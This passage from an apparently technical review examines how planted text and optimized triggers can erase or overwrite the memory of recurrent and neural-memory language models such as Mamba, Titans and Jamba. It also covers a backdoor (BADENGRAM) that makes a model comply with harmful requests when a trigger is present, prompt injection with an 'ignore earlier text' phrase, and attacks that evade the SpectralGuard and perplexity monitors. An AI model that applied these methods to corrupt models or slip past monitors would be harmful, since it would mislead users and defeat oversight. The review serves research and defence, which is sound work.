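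Pythia is the intended comparison because it has the same size and training data as Mamba but uses attention. Its skill rose by 41% under the phrases, but it started so close to zero that the change is less than one percentage point of accuracy. Pythia was already guessing without the phrases, so the test can't measure whether they would have made it forget.

SmolLM3 avoids that problem. It starts with a perfect score and keeps it, so it clearly retains the target abstract. But its developers trained it to follow instructions, which may have led it to ignore such stray phrases. Mamba had no such training, and Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of similar size that did. They base their claim that the weakness is architectural on the mechanism, not on this comparison.

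### Overwriting or a misleading cue

A phrase can also lower the score without erasing anything. If the phrase looks like an answer the model has already given, a model that merely continues text may treat the earlier document as finished. Le Mercier and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two nearly identical fake answers. One stated that the earlier content was unsafe and permanently deleted, and it lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points. The other stated that the content was safe and permanently kept, and it still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, so a request to forget can't fully explain the drop. But both phrases imitate an answer, so the test doesn't separate a loss of stored information from confusion about where the document ends.

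Le Mercier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for triggers based on their effect on the internal state. These triggers raised the cosine similarity at the output of the model's first block above 0.998, higher than the six-token search had reached on the hidden state. Although overwriting was nearly complete by this measure, most of these triggers reduced the benchmark score less than the plain phrases did.

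The researchers then changed the objective to maximizing the size of block 29's output. The resulting trigger lowered the score to 0.117, below the result for six of the seven phrases. They had chosen block 29 because the size of its output had a correlation of −0.97 with the benchmark score across the phrases. However, that figure seems to depend on a scoring error. For one phrase, the scoring program cut the first letter off every answer, so all of them counted as wrong. An earlier version of the paper therefore gave this phrase a score of zero and put Mamba's average fall at 71%. After the correction, accuracy under the phrase was 59.7%. The published correlation matches the scores only if the faulty zero is included. With the corrected average, the correlation is roughly −0.5.

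The success of the second search still suggests that the middle of the network matters, but the evidence that one layer explains nearly all of the damage is now much weaker. Someone attacking a neural memory would probably have to test which layers' writes affect the answers before choosing what to maximize.

### Hybrids and the collapse of Jamba

Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. The rest use attention, which can look up the target abstract even if the recurrent layers have lost it. This probably explains why the plain phrases had almost no effect. A second hybrid, Nemotron-3-Nano, started at 0.892 and scored at least 0.900 with six of the phrases, but dropped to 0.683 with the seventh.

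One optimized trigger of 12 tokens, which contained the special marker that separates documents in training data, reduced Jamba's score to zero. It did the same to Mamba and Pythia, although Pythia has no recurrent state to overwrite. Three instruction-tuned Transformers, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, resisted the trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the trigger probably causes a mixed failure, in which the model partly responds to the marker's meaning, and that the failure isn't specific to recurrent models.

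There is also some doubt about the zeros. The paper's appendix attributes Mamba's score of zero after the marker alone to the scoring error. The longer trigger contains the same marker, so the same error may have affected its results. The skill score never goes below zero, so it is the same whether the model guesses or the program misreads every answer. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that a planted passage can defeat a hybrid by overwriting its memory.

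For that claim, Le Mercier and colleagues rely more on a second benchmark, which measures how often a model follows an instruction planted in its input. Adding a combination of the earlier phrase types raised the attack's success rate on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. On two pure Transformer models, the rate rose from 0.403 to 0.510 for Llama with 8 billion parameters and fell from 0.272 to 0.165 for Llama with 70 billion.

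The large difference is hard to interpret because the combined phrase includes an explicit instruction to ignore earlier text, which made the attack less successful on the larger Llama model. A fake answer alone multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. Since fake answers cause most of the damage in the Mamba tests, this result doesn't support the claim that recurrent layers have a specific weakness. The smaller Llama fits that claim better, because a fake answer slightly reduced the attack's success there. Together, the tests don't establish whether overwritten states contributed to Jamba's behavior.

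### Mamba-2 and searches that exploit the scoring

Mamba-2 simplifies the decay by having each head, a section of the layer with its own state, multiply all the entries in its state by the same number. A single token can therefore clear an entire head, but an attacker has to clear many heads to remove most of the layer's state. The same geometric argument applies.

The seven phrases had mixed effects on Mamba-2, whose score started at only 0.117. One raised it to 0.267. Le Mercier and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash propose new phrases, test them on the benchmark and refine them based on the scores. Of 95 phrases, 37 reduced the score to zero, and all 37 imitated an answer. Mamba-2's accuracy fell from about 56% to just below 50%. Even a fake answer that only mentioned pleasant weather reduced the score to 0.017, which again suggests that a phrase's form matters more than its content.

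In the same kind of search on the original Mamba, 38 of the 146 phrases scored near zero only because of the scoring error. The search kept producing phrases that triggered this defect in the test. Of the others, the most effective was the fake answer that lowered the score by 7.5 points. Anyone optimizing text against a neural memory would face the same risk and need to check directly that the weights had changed as expected, instead of relying on the benchmark score.

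### A step that does not measure error

Unlike surprise, Mamba's Δₜ is computed from the current token's vector without comparing that vector with the state. The same vector always produces the same Δₜ, whether the state already contains the information or contradicts it. In higher blocks, the vector also carries information from earlier text, but the block still doesn't compare it with its own state. Under the Titans rule, by contrast, the gradient is zero if the memory already returns the right value.

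Someone attacking Mamba therefore doesn't need to know what the model has stored. A token with a large Δₜ shrinks the old state whatever it contains, and repeating the token shrinks it by the same factor again, whereas repetition usually reduces surprise.

Mamba's decay shrinks the whole state, while a delta-rule write changes only what the memory returns for keys that overlap with the one just written. In a linear memory with 64-component keys and no forgetting, six delta-rule writes can affect at most six independent key directions, however large their errors are. Six tokens that each halve Mamba's state would leave less than 2% of everything it held before.

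*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), which describes another recurrent language model, likewise distinguishes input-dependent decay from delta-rule error correction. But Gated DeltaNet and Titans combine the two, since their forgetting factors also depend on the token. The Mamba experiments are most relevant to these forgetting factors and, to some extent, to the step gate, which in TTT layers also depends only on the token's vector. The experiments provide no evidence on how easily text can raise the associative loss.

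Researchers could test both parts with a similar search. On the Gated DeltaNet layers of an open model such as Qwen3.5, they could look for short strings that drive the forgetting factor towards complete erasure. On a released TTT model, which has no forgetting factor, they could use write size as the objective instead of cosine similarity. With 1,000 candidates for each of six positions, one search would take about 6,000 evaluations for each preceding text.

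## From a large write to a lasting effect

An attacker who forces a large write has changed some weights, but not yet an answer. The argument that surprise-driven memories are easy to exploit rests on five premises:

1. The attacker can write text that raises the memory's error.
2. A larger error causes a larger write.
3. The write changes what the memory returns later, and through it the model's answers.
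4. The change lasts until it matters.
5. The change goes in the direction the attacker wants.

A white-box attacker can probably raise the error, and with a squared-error loss a larger error makes the write larger, unless the same text closes the step gate. But the size of the write doesn't determine what happens afterward, and how much has to happen for the attack to succeed depends on the attacker's goal.

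### Erasing, planting and wasting capacity

The report in the earlier example gives the payment date as Monday. In the toy memory, the key (1, 0) can stand for the payment date and the value (1, 0) for Monday.

To *erase* this association, an attacker only has to stop the memory from returning Monday. The planted text must produce a key close to the one for the payment date, but almost any conflicting value will do. To *plant* an association, the attacker needs the memory to return Tuesday instead, so both the key and the value have to be right. To *waste capacity*, the attacker fills the memory with junk so that it returns everything else less accurately. Any keys and values will work for this, as long as the text keeps causing new errors.

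| Aim | Does the error have to be large? | Which readings have to change? | Does the change have to last? | What does the attacker have to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase an association | It saves tokens | Those for one key | Yes, but forgetting does not undo it | The key |
| Plant an association | No, repetition can make up for size | Those for one key | Yes, and forgetting weakens it | The key and the value |
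| Waste capacity | Yes, on many different tokens | Those for many keys | Yes, until the user needs the lost content | Neither |

### Repeating and alternating the hostile token

The hostile token from the toy memory has the key (1, 0) and the value (−1, 0), and its first copy lowers the top-left weight from 1 to 0.6, a write of 0.4. If the attacker repeats it, the next two copies cause writes of 0.32 and 0.256. Each one removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after n copies the weight is

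m = −1 + 2 × 0.8ⁿ

Three copies bring the weight to 0.02, which erases the association, and sixteen bring it to −0.94, which stores the hostile value almost completely. The sixteen writes add up to 1.94. More copies could not raise the total above 2, because each copy makes the next one less surprising.

The attacker can keep the surprise from fading by alternating between the values −1 and +1, so each token contradicts the last. The writes then settle at about 0.22 each, while the weight swings between −0.11 and 0.11. After sixteen tokens the writes add up to 3.65, nearly twice the total for repetition, but the weight has only moved from 1 to 0.14. Alternation therefore erases the old value without storing a new one. A passage that repeatedly corrected the payment date might have a similar effect if its sentences produced nearly the same key each time.

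An attacker who simply maximized the total write size would choose alternation, even if the aim was to plant something.

Momentum makes repetition more effective and alternation less effective. With a momentum factor of 0.5, five copies of the hostile token bring the weight to −0.98, compared with −0.34 under the plain rule. With alternation, the steady write falls from 0.22 to 0.14, because each write carries over part of the previous one, which went in the opposite direction.

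### Copies that share a chunk

These figures apply when the layer handles tokens one at a time. If sixteen copies of the hostile token fall in one chunk, the layer computes all their gradients at the starting weight of 1. Each copy then lowers the weight by 0.4, so it ends at −5.4, far beyond the planted value of −1. A second such chunk would move it to 8.7.

With a step gate of θ, n copies in one chunk change the weight by 2θn times the error. With sixteen copies per chunk, the weight lands exactly on the planted value if θ is 1/32, and overshoots it by more with each chunk if θ is above 1/16.

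Ordinary text also contains repetition, such as rows of dashes, empty table cells and indented code, so the outer loop must already have made the step gate small enough to prevent this. Hu's measurements on released TTT models fit this inference. Even at the upper end of the typical range, where each token corrects 4% of the error, sixteen copies in a chunk would correct only about 64% of it.

However, the step gate depends on the token, and training penalizes a large gate only when tokens repeat within a chunk. A token that almost never did so during training could have a much larger gate, and an attacker could search for such tokens. Nobody appears to have checked whether any exist.

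Chunking also helps the attacker when the gate is small enough to be safe. With θ = 0.03, sixteen copies bring the weight to −0.26 if the layer processes them one at a time, but to −0.92 if they share a chunk. Sixteen alternating tokens in one chunk bring it to 0.04. Repetition within a chunk doesn't reduce surprise, and only the gate limits how far a repeated phrase can move the weight.

### How far a write reaches

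In a linear memory, a write changes later readings only for queries that overlap with the written key. The size of the write limits the total change, because the squared changes in readings across any full set of perpendicular, unit-length keys add up to the square of that size.

Suppose a junk token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and a value that points in the opposite direction from what the toy memory returns for that key. Its write also has size 0.4. It changes the reading for (1, 0) by 0.24 and the reading for (0, 1) by 0.32, and the squares of these changes add up to 0.16, or 0.4². The hostile token's write changes one reading by the full 0.4 and leaves the other unchanged.

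In a memory with 64 such keys, a junk token that overlapped equally with all of them would change each reading by only 0.05. Changing all 64 readings by 0.4 would take a combined write of 3.2, eight times what it takes to change one. Wasting capacity therefore takes a much larger write than erasing a chosen association.

Real keys are unlikely to be at right angles to each other. Titans passes its keys through SiLU, which leaves few strongly negative entries, and vectors with mostly positive entries overlap more than random ones. In a deep memory, different keys also share hidden units, so a write for one key can change the readings for others that hardly overlap with it. Both effects would spread the damage further than in the toy memory.

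A changed reading must then affect the model's output. Behrouz and colleagues argue that in the "memory as a context" variant of Titans, the attention module can determine whether the retrieved memory is needed. This might let it filter out a damaged reading. But the layer also reads the memory again right after writing to it and combines the result with the attention module's output. The attention module cannot filter this second reading, so a planted write could affect the output for its own segment.

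### How much the memory contributes to the output

Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt Titans and removed its parts one at a time. Their results suggest that the memory's contribution varies a lot by task. In a word-prediction test on texts of 128 tokens, split into four chunks, adding the memory raised accuracy by 0.28 percentage points in a model with persistent tokens (trained vectors placed before every input) and by 0.20 points in one without them. On a forecasting task, the memory alone slightly outperformed two standard models.

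The memory made the largest difference in recommending films, where it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.34 to 0.44. This score is 1 if the right film always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The result is hard to interpret because the model with memory had the right film in its top five only 14.3% of the time. If each prediction has one right answer, the mean reciprocal rank then cannot exceed 0.29, so the paper must calculate at least one of the two scores in an unusual way. The memory hardly changed the top-five rate, which was 14.0% without it.

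In the test closest to the attacker's situation, Di Nepi and colleagues froze all of the network except the memory. Over 50 passes of memory updates on news articles, accuracy varied only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly got worse with more passes. They suggest that the fixed projections no longer matched the memory as it changed.

If this held for larger models, a planted passage would be unlikely to change an answer. But the articles were ordinary text, and an average score can stay the same while individual answers change. Ablations can also understate the risk, because a model trained without a memory learns to do without one, whereas a corrupted memory may mislead a model that relies on it. Hu's TTT model, for instance, did far worse with reversed writes than with a frozen memory.

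The evidence that a memory can control a model's output is stronger when an attacker chooses the memory's contents directly. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that use short runs of tokens to look up trained vectors, then add those vectors to their internal computation through a gate. They changed 0.019% of the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, all in the pathway that connects the memory to the rest of the model. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in a standard test when a trigger phrase was present and 0.9% when it was absent.

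In a small model with the same kind of memory, the hidden behavior appeared in 96.6% of triggered cases. Fogel and colleagues got the same rate when they copied the attacked memory's outputs into a clean model, so these outputs alone were enough to steer it. However, the attackers edited the weights of a finished model over hundreds of training steps to produce the harmful answer. Someone who plants text has far less control, and text optimized to force a large write isn't optimized to produce a particular answer.

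### What surprising text does once a model has learned it

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning a surprising text changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. (Chen Sun of Google DeepMind, who led this work, is not the Yu Sun who led the TTT paper.) The team trained language models on one surprising text at a time. After learning from one text that people associate joy with the color vermilion, a model also began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

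The researchers built 1,320 texts around twelve keywords. They inserted each text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, where it replaced one of eight examples. They measured how much more probable the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme. The probability the model gave the keyword before training was the best predictor of this spread, and was more reliable than the overall loss on the text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures were enough to produce it.

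They also tested whether the surprise caused the spread. They rewrote the texts that had spread most to make the keyword easier to predict. In PaLM 2, this cut the spread by a median of 75%, and the model still learned the original text.

Sun and colleagues also found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced the spread in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, yet the model memorized the text about as well as before. The largest changes seem to have caused most of the side effects without being necessary for memorization. If neural memories behave the same way, very large writes could be better at disturbing other readings than at planting a fact.

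It is unclear how much of this applies to a neural memory. The low-probability keywords had high surprisal, which isn't the same as a high associative loss. Training also changed the whole network through repeated steps on next-token prediction. The link between improbable keywords and spread was much weaker when the researchers put the same texts in the prompt instead. A neural memory falls between training and prompting, since reading a text changes weights, but only those of a small network. Sun and colleagues also don't know what causes the spread. It grew with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the explanation that surprising texts require larger changes doesn't fit all three models.

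### How long the change lasts

If the forgetting rate α in Titans stays constant, the share of an earlier write that remains after n tokens is

(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.001, half of a write is gone after about 700 tokens. For half of it to survive 16,000 tokens, α would have to be about 0.00004.

Forgetting moves the planted value in the toy memory from −0.94 back towards zero, so a planted association gradually turns into an erased one. But it doesn't restore an association that the attacker erased unless the model reads the fact again in new text.

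Such text has a strong effect because a true value also causes a large write when it is surprising. Suppose sixteen hostile copies have brought the weight to −0.94, and the report then repeats the original date. That date is now surprising, so its first mention causes a write of 0.39, almost as large as the hostile token's first write. Three mentions bring the weight back to about zero, and ten bring it to 0.79. Without the attack, these mentions would have caused no writes. A fact that a document keeps repeating is therefore hard to suppress for long. Facts are most exposed when they appear only once, before the planted passage, and nobody asks about them until later.

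Published recall tests give some idea of how long a single item can last. In these tests, the model has to retrieve one out-of-place item hidden in a long text. This item resembles a planted passage, but it is harmless and doesn't have to displace an earlier value. Behrouz and colleagues ran three versions of the test on a Titans model without attention, so any recall had to come from the memory. With texts of 16,000 tokens, it scored 96.2%, 80.2% and 80.6%. A TTT model scored 88.4%, 4.4% and 0% at that length, but 60.2% on the second version with texts of 2,000 tokens.

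If these results hold up, a planted association could last through a long document in Titans, but later text would often overwrite it in a TTT layer. The scores come from the developers of Titans, and the independent reimplementation did not match their other results. On a forecasting dataset that both teams used, the memory's squared error was 0.487 in the reimplementation and 0.420 in the original paper.

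Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, raise the possibility that surprising content lasts too long. They tested four kinds of memory, each connected in five ways to a model that predicts what a camera will see next as it moves through a maze. In four of the five, the model with a Titans-style memory had a larger image error than the model without added memory. They suggest that early, surprising scenes may overpower recent ones, which are more useful for predicting the next image.

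This would help an attacker, who could plant a passage early and rely on it to persist. But Laird and Clark did not measure which scenes the memory kept, and most of the differences from the model without added memory were small compared with the variation between training runs. They also propose another explanation, that shortcuts in training biased the model's gradients. The update rule they print has no separate term that shrinks old weights, so it may retain early content longer than Titans would. In the toy memory, a later token with the same key overwrites even an early surprise.

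### Who chooses the direction

Opening the step gate makes a write larger without changing its direction, so an attacker who controls nothing else can only strengthen the write that the text would have produced anyway.

The small-model experiments by Fogel and colleagues show a similar division between gate and content. When they trained only the parameters that compute the gate, the hidden behavior never appeared in any of three runs. When they trained only the parameters that shape the retrieved content, it appeared in about 96% of triggered cases in two runs and never in the third. In models with the full attack, the attack still worked 95.1% of the time after they restored the original gates, but only 8.9% of the time after they restored the original content pathway. The gate still had to be open, since closing it during the trigger reduced the rate to 0.3%.

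The comparison is limited because these attacks targeted a model's weights before deployment, and the gate controlled how much the model read from a fixed table, not how much it wrote. But in both designs the gate only scales content that other parameters produce.

Antonelli and colleagues found that test-time updates can weaken a model's safety training. But the attacker may not control the direction of those updates. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that harmful prompts tended to amplify whatever behavior the model already had.

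For planting, the largest write can even be in the wrong direction. The vector opposite to "Monday" causes the largest write, but it need not mean "Tuesday", or anything else that later layers can interpret. The vectors for two weekdays are probably similar. If Tuesday is (0.9, 0.44) in the toy memory, the first token that pairs it with the payment date has an error of 0.45 and causes a write of 0.09, less than a quarter of the hostile token's write. A search for maximum surprise would reject this token, although ten copies would move the memory 89% of the way from Monday to Tuesday.

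The attacker can avoid the problem without optimization by writing that the payment date is Tuesday. The model's projections then produce a suitable key and value, as they would for any sentence about the date. The same sentence can mislead an ordinary Transformer while it remains in the context. Optimization could make the write stronger or help a false claim persist through more of the text that follows, but every change to the wording could also move the key away from the one that the user's question will produce.

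## Defences that discount surprising tokens

One way to protect a neural memory is to make it respond less to very surprising tokens, but a rare fact can be just as surprising as a hostile token. Suppose a report mentions an account number once, and the memory's loss is 4 on both that number and a planted token. A defence that depends only on the loss has to treat the two alike, so it either stores both or suppresses both.

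In Google's announcement, Behrouz and colleagues write that a large gradient marks the input as "important or anomalous". Giving such input priority seems likely to help on ordinary text, since Cui's cache worked best when it kept the tokens with the largest writes. A defence can limit all large writes and lose part of that benefit, or it can limit them selectively by using further information, such as the surrounding tokens, the probability of the text or the state of the memory.

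### Huber loss

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, take the first approach. They present MIRAS, a framework that describes a sequence model by four choices: the structure of its memory, the loss the memory learns from, how it retains old content, and the algorithm that updates it. Most existing designs use squared error or a dot product as the loss. Yaad, one of three new models in the paper, uses a form of *Huber loss*, which statisticians developed to keep outliers from dominating an estimate:

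H(a) = ½a² if |a| ≤ δ, H(a) = δ(|a| − ½δ) if |a| > δ

Here a is the error and δ is a threshold. Up to the threshold, this is ordinary squared error. Beyond it, the loss rises in a straight line, so its slope stays at δ however large the error becomes. If the Huber loss applies to the length of the error vector, a linear memory with keys of length 1 has

||∇ℓ|| = min(||e||, δ)

The mild and contradictory tokens in the toy memory had errors of 0.1 and 2, so under squared error the contradictory token's write was 20 times as large. With δ = 0.5, the gradients are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ratio falls to 5. With a step size of 0.2, which makes up for the factor of ½, the mild token still causes a write of 0.02, but the contradictory token's write falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

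An attacker can overcome the cap by repeating the contradictory token. Ten copies erase the stored value under the cap, compared with three under the plain rule. But an honest author may mention a rare fact only once. If the error on that fact is 2, the mention corrects 5% of the error under the cap instead of 20%. The cap may therefore harm the user with the account number more than an attacker who has room for a few extra sentences.

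Huber loss also does nothing against a plausible falsehood. The token that paired the payment date with Tuesday had an error of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so planting a false weekday takes as many tokens as before. Only erasing an association or filling the memory with junk takes more. Capping the step gate or clipping the gradient, which shrinks it if it exceeds a set length, limits single writes in much the same way, and an attacker can get around either just as easily by repeating the write.

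### The threshold in Yaad

Yaad's rule differs slightly from the one above. When the length of the error exceeds the threshold, the layer replaces the gradient of the squared error with δ times the gradient of the sum of the absolute errors of the memory's outputs. For a linear memory, every output with a non-zero error then contributes the same amount, however small its error.

Suppose a memory has 64 outputs, δ is 0.5, and the squared loss has a factor of ½. If the error is spread evenly over the outputs and its length is just under 0.5, the gradient norm is also just under 0.5. If the error is slightly longer, the norm jumps to 4, so crossing the threshold can make a write larger. The gradient norm is still capped, but at eight times δ. The jump would be gentler in practice, because Behrouz and colleagues replace the sign of each error with a smooth approximation. The outer loop can also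 adjust the thresholds and step gates to compensate.

Huber loss limits only the effect of a large error at the memory's output. Yaad's memory has two layers and a LayerNorm, so an attacker could still try to raise the hidden activity or shrink the vector before normalization. The attacker could also try to open the step gate.

The threshold δ also depends on the incoming token. A small trained projection computes it from the token's vector, with a separate value for each channel, so an attacker could look for hostile tokens that raise their own thresholds. A developer could prevent this by fixing δ, but Behrouz and colleagues found that this lowered Yaad's average score on language tasks from 53.98 to 52.19. Using squared error throughout, with no threshold, lowered it only to 53.04.

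### Yaad's experiments

The experiments in the main text of the MIRAS paper used no adversarial inputs. Behrouz and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on text prediction, common-sense questions and recall of a single item hidden in a long text. At the largest size, Yaad's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.18, compared with 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. Yaad averaged 92.9% across nine recall tests, compared with 92.1% for Memora, a related model that uses squared error.

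The third model, Moneta, sums the cubes of the errors, so its gradient grows with the square of the error. The errors of 0.1 and 2 would produce gradients that differ by a factor of 400. Yet Moneta had the highest recall average, at 93.5%. With 8,000 tokens of synthetic noise as the surrounding text, it scored 98.8% and Yaad 94.4%. Behrouz and colleagues take this as evidence that Moneta's loss and its rule for retaining old content are more robust to noise. But the retention rule seems the more likely explanation, because the loss exaggerates large errors. A model that amplifies outliers and one that limits them both did well, so these tests can't show how either would cope with hostile text.

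There is weak evidence that Yaad's cap hurts recall. On the hardest recall test, with texts of 4,000 tokens, Yaad found the item 67.4% of the time. In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues report 89.4% on the same test for the memory module of Titans, which uses squared error. But Titans also uses momentum, which Yaad lacks, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone.

The MIRAS paper derives another loss that is "robust" in a different sense. It prepares the memory for small shifts in a value by assuming the worst value within a distance Δ of the real one. In a linear memory, its gradient has length ||e|| + Δ. With Δ = 0.5, the two toy tokens would have gradients of length 0.6 and 2.5, so the hostile write would be larger than under squared error.

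Google's announcement describes Yaad more modestly, as a model that doesn't overreact to problems like a single typo in a large document. Huber loss suits that case well because typos are accidental, and nobody repeats them until they take effect.

### Surprise over a window of tokens

ATLAS uses the neighbouring tokens. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the Titans rule, even with momentum, can make the memory store individual tokens and miss their context. The ATLAS update therefore reduces the loss on the last c tokens together:

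Σ γᵢ ||M(kᵢ) − vᵢ||², summed over the last c tokens

Each gate γᵢ depends on the input and lies between 0 and 1, where a value near 0 removes a token from the update. Behrouz and colleagues describe the result as the surprise of a local context instead of a single token, which suggests that one adversarial token would have less effect when the tokens around it are ordinary.

However, the formula sums the gradients rather than averaging them, so if the memory already fits the other tokens in the window, their gradients are zero and the hostile token's gradient keeps its full size. The token also stays in the window for c updates. Suppose the toy memory has c = 4, every gate is 0.1, and the tokens after the hostile one have no error and keys at right angles to its key. The hostile token lowers the weight from 1 to 0.6 at the first update and to −0.18 by the fourth, the same effect as four copies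 each used in one update.

In a trained model, the gates would probably be smaller to allow for this. If each were 0.025, the first update would lower the weight by only 0.1, but after four updates the weight would be 0.63, close to the 0.6 that one ordinary write produces. The window spreads the change over several updates without reducing it much. So a window doesn't necessarily dilute a hostile token or raise the number of such tokens an attacker needs, and with larger gates it lowers that number. Dilution would have to come from the gates, if the outer loop had trained them to close on tokens that don't fit their surroundings.

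Nearby text can help when it contradicts the hostile token, but a true statement 10,000 tokens earlier has no effect. If the window contains both the true payment date and the planted value, their gradients point in opposite directions and the weight moves towards zero. This stops the attacker from planting the new value while both are in the window, but it still erases the old one.

The published recall scores also show no sign of dilution. If the window had weakened isolated surprises, ATLAS's recall should have been lower than that of Titans. In the hardest test, with texts of 8,000 tokens, ATLAS found the hidden item 86.2% of the time and Titans 85.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the window's effect on single surprising tokens, because ATLAS also has a larger memory capacity and a different optimizer, and the hidden item is longer than one token.

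The optimizer may limit hostile tokens more than the window does. ATLAS uses Muon, which replaces the accumulated gradient with approximately the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix acts with equal strength in each of its independent directions. In a linear memory that starts with no momentum, errors of 0.1 and 2 on the same key would therefore produce writes of about the same size, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by causing a larger error.

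But Muon also enlarges small gradients, so an attacker might be able to waste memory capacity by causing only mild errors in many different directions. Muon's effect on hostile text is an inference from the formula, since Behrouz and colleagues evaluated ATLAS on language tasks and long-text recall.

### Screening text by perplexity

Another defence checks the perplexity of text, which is the exponential of its average surprisal, before the model stores it. A filter can flag passages whose tokens are very improbable under a language model. It could catch the nonsense strings that overwrote Mamba's state.

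The filter is more likely to catch a short string if it averages over less text. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3, and an attacker inserts six tokens with a surprisal of 9.2 into a passage of 1,000. The perplexity of the whole passage rises only from 20.1 to 20.8, but the perplexity of a 20-token window containing all six is 129.

However, short windows cause false alarms because legitimate text also contains improbable strings. A random six-digit account number has a million possibilities, so its total surprisal is at least 13.8 however good the language model is. If the number takes two tokens, their perplexity is 1,000. Rare surnames, arbitrary identifiers in code, and text in a language that the screening model was barely trained on produce similar scores. The filter therefore tends to flag the details that a long-term memory is supposed to keep.

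It also misses hostile text that reads naturally, such as a sentence that moves the payment date to Tuesday. Repeating the text makes it look even safer, because the language model can predict the copies. If the first copy of a sentence has an average surprisal of 3 and each of the next fifteen has 0.3, the average over all sixteen is 0.47, a perplexity of 1.6. But if the copies are in the same chunk, the later ones can cause writes as large as the first.

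Bonetto, an independent researcher, included a perplexity filter as a baseline for SpectralGuard, a monitor for Mamba and similar models. On 250 hostile and 250 harmless prompts, the filter reportedly caught 31% of the hostile ones and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Those rates imply that about 94% of its alarms were correct, but Bonetto gives 42%. If that figure is right, the filter must have flagged about 43% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from Wikipedia, so even a reliable false-alarm rate would be a poor guide to how often the filter flags harmless code or foreign-language text.

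Bonetto also tested attackers who adapt to a detector that scores texts by their wording. The detector's performance is given as AUC, which is 1 if it ranks every hostile text as more suspicious than every harmless one and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Bonetto measured damage as the fall in Mamba's *spectral radius*, which describes how much of the old state survives each token. For attacks that optimized damage and disguise together, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.70 across five settings.

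In this family of attacks, better disguise came with more damage. As the detector's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.70, the damage rose from 0.08 to 0.56. These results don't support Bonetto's conclusion that attackers face a trade-off between damage and disguise. However, the detector still had some success against the most damaging setting, and no attack combined serious damage with wording that the detector couldn't distinguish from ordinary text.

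Bonetto's theorem states that hostile inputs can evade any detector based only on a model's outputs. This is too strong, because a detector that flags every text would catch them, although it would be useless in practice. The proof also assumes that some sequence of real tokens can produce the required internal values while keeping the output normal. That may well be true of particular models, but it needs testing.

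### SpectralGuard

Bonetto's own defence reads the model's internal state. It tracks the spectral radius, which is the largest share of any entry in Mamba's state that survives a token:

ρ = maxᵢ exp(Δₜaᵢ)

Here the aᵢ are Mamba's fixed decay parameters and Δₜ is the token's step. If ρ stays at 0.98, the slowest-fading entry keeps 82% of its content after ten tokens, compared with about 0.001% if ρ stays at 0.32. A low spectral radius therefore means the whole state is fading quickly.

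Bonetto created hostile prompts with a white-box attack that lowers the sum of ρ over all tokens. The attack starts from harmless prompts written by GPT-4, follows the gradient for 50 steps and converts the result back into valid tokens. On the 130-million-parameter Mamba, the average ρ reportedly fell from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy on a recall task fell from 72.3% to 19.8%.

The first version of SpectralGuard raised an alarm when ρ in one layer fell below a threshold. It flagged 67% of harmless prompts and had an F1 score of 0.619. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 on equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts. The full version passes statistics about ρ from all 24 layers to a simple classifier. It caught 245 of 250 hostile prompts and flagged 15 of 250 harmless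 ones, for an F1 of 0.961.

Bonetto then had attackers imitate the statistics of harmless text across all the layers. The guard's F1 fell to 0.842 against these attacks. It caught 80% of them and flagged 10% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 prompts were hostile, it would catch 80 of them and raise 990 false alarms. These figures don't measure how much damage the missed attacks still did, so some of them may have become harmless.

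These results call for caution, and not only because they come from a single-author preprint. Bonetto says the hostile prompts in the detection protocol were texts with their words shuffled. Their average ρ in the monitored layer was 0.9090, compared with 0.9086 for harmless text, so ρ did not collapse there. A separate analysis found the collapse in layers 4 to 10, so the full guard could have detected something that the single-layer version missed. But the score of 0.961 may partly measure how well a classifier recognizes scrambled text.

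Other figures are hard to believe. Bonetto reports that the model solved 61.3% of school mathematics problems before the attack, although a language model with 130 million parameters would normally solve almost none. Bonetto also estimates that Mamba can remember 1.17 million tokens when ρ is 0.98, but the published formula gives roughly 600 tokens with the error tolerance used elsewhere in the paper.

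When Bonetto limited ρ to 0.99 in one layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. But in another experiment, prompts with a natural ρ of at least 0.95 had an accuracy above 80%. Interfering with the layer may therefore have caused most of the drop, whatever the value of ρ, so the intervention is less clear evidence of a link between ρ and recall than the size of the drop suggests.

Monitoring every layer added about 15% to the running time. Bonetto also tried the method on Zamba2, which has both recurrent and attention layers, and got an F1 of 0.891 with prompts made on the small Mamba. But Zamba2's attention layers could still retrieve earlier text, so a low ρ didn't necessarily mean the model had lost it.

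### Monitoring the size of writes

The same idea applies most directly to the forgetting factors in Titans and Gated DeltaNet. A monitor could raise an alarm when these factors approach values that would completely erase the memory.

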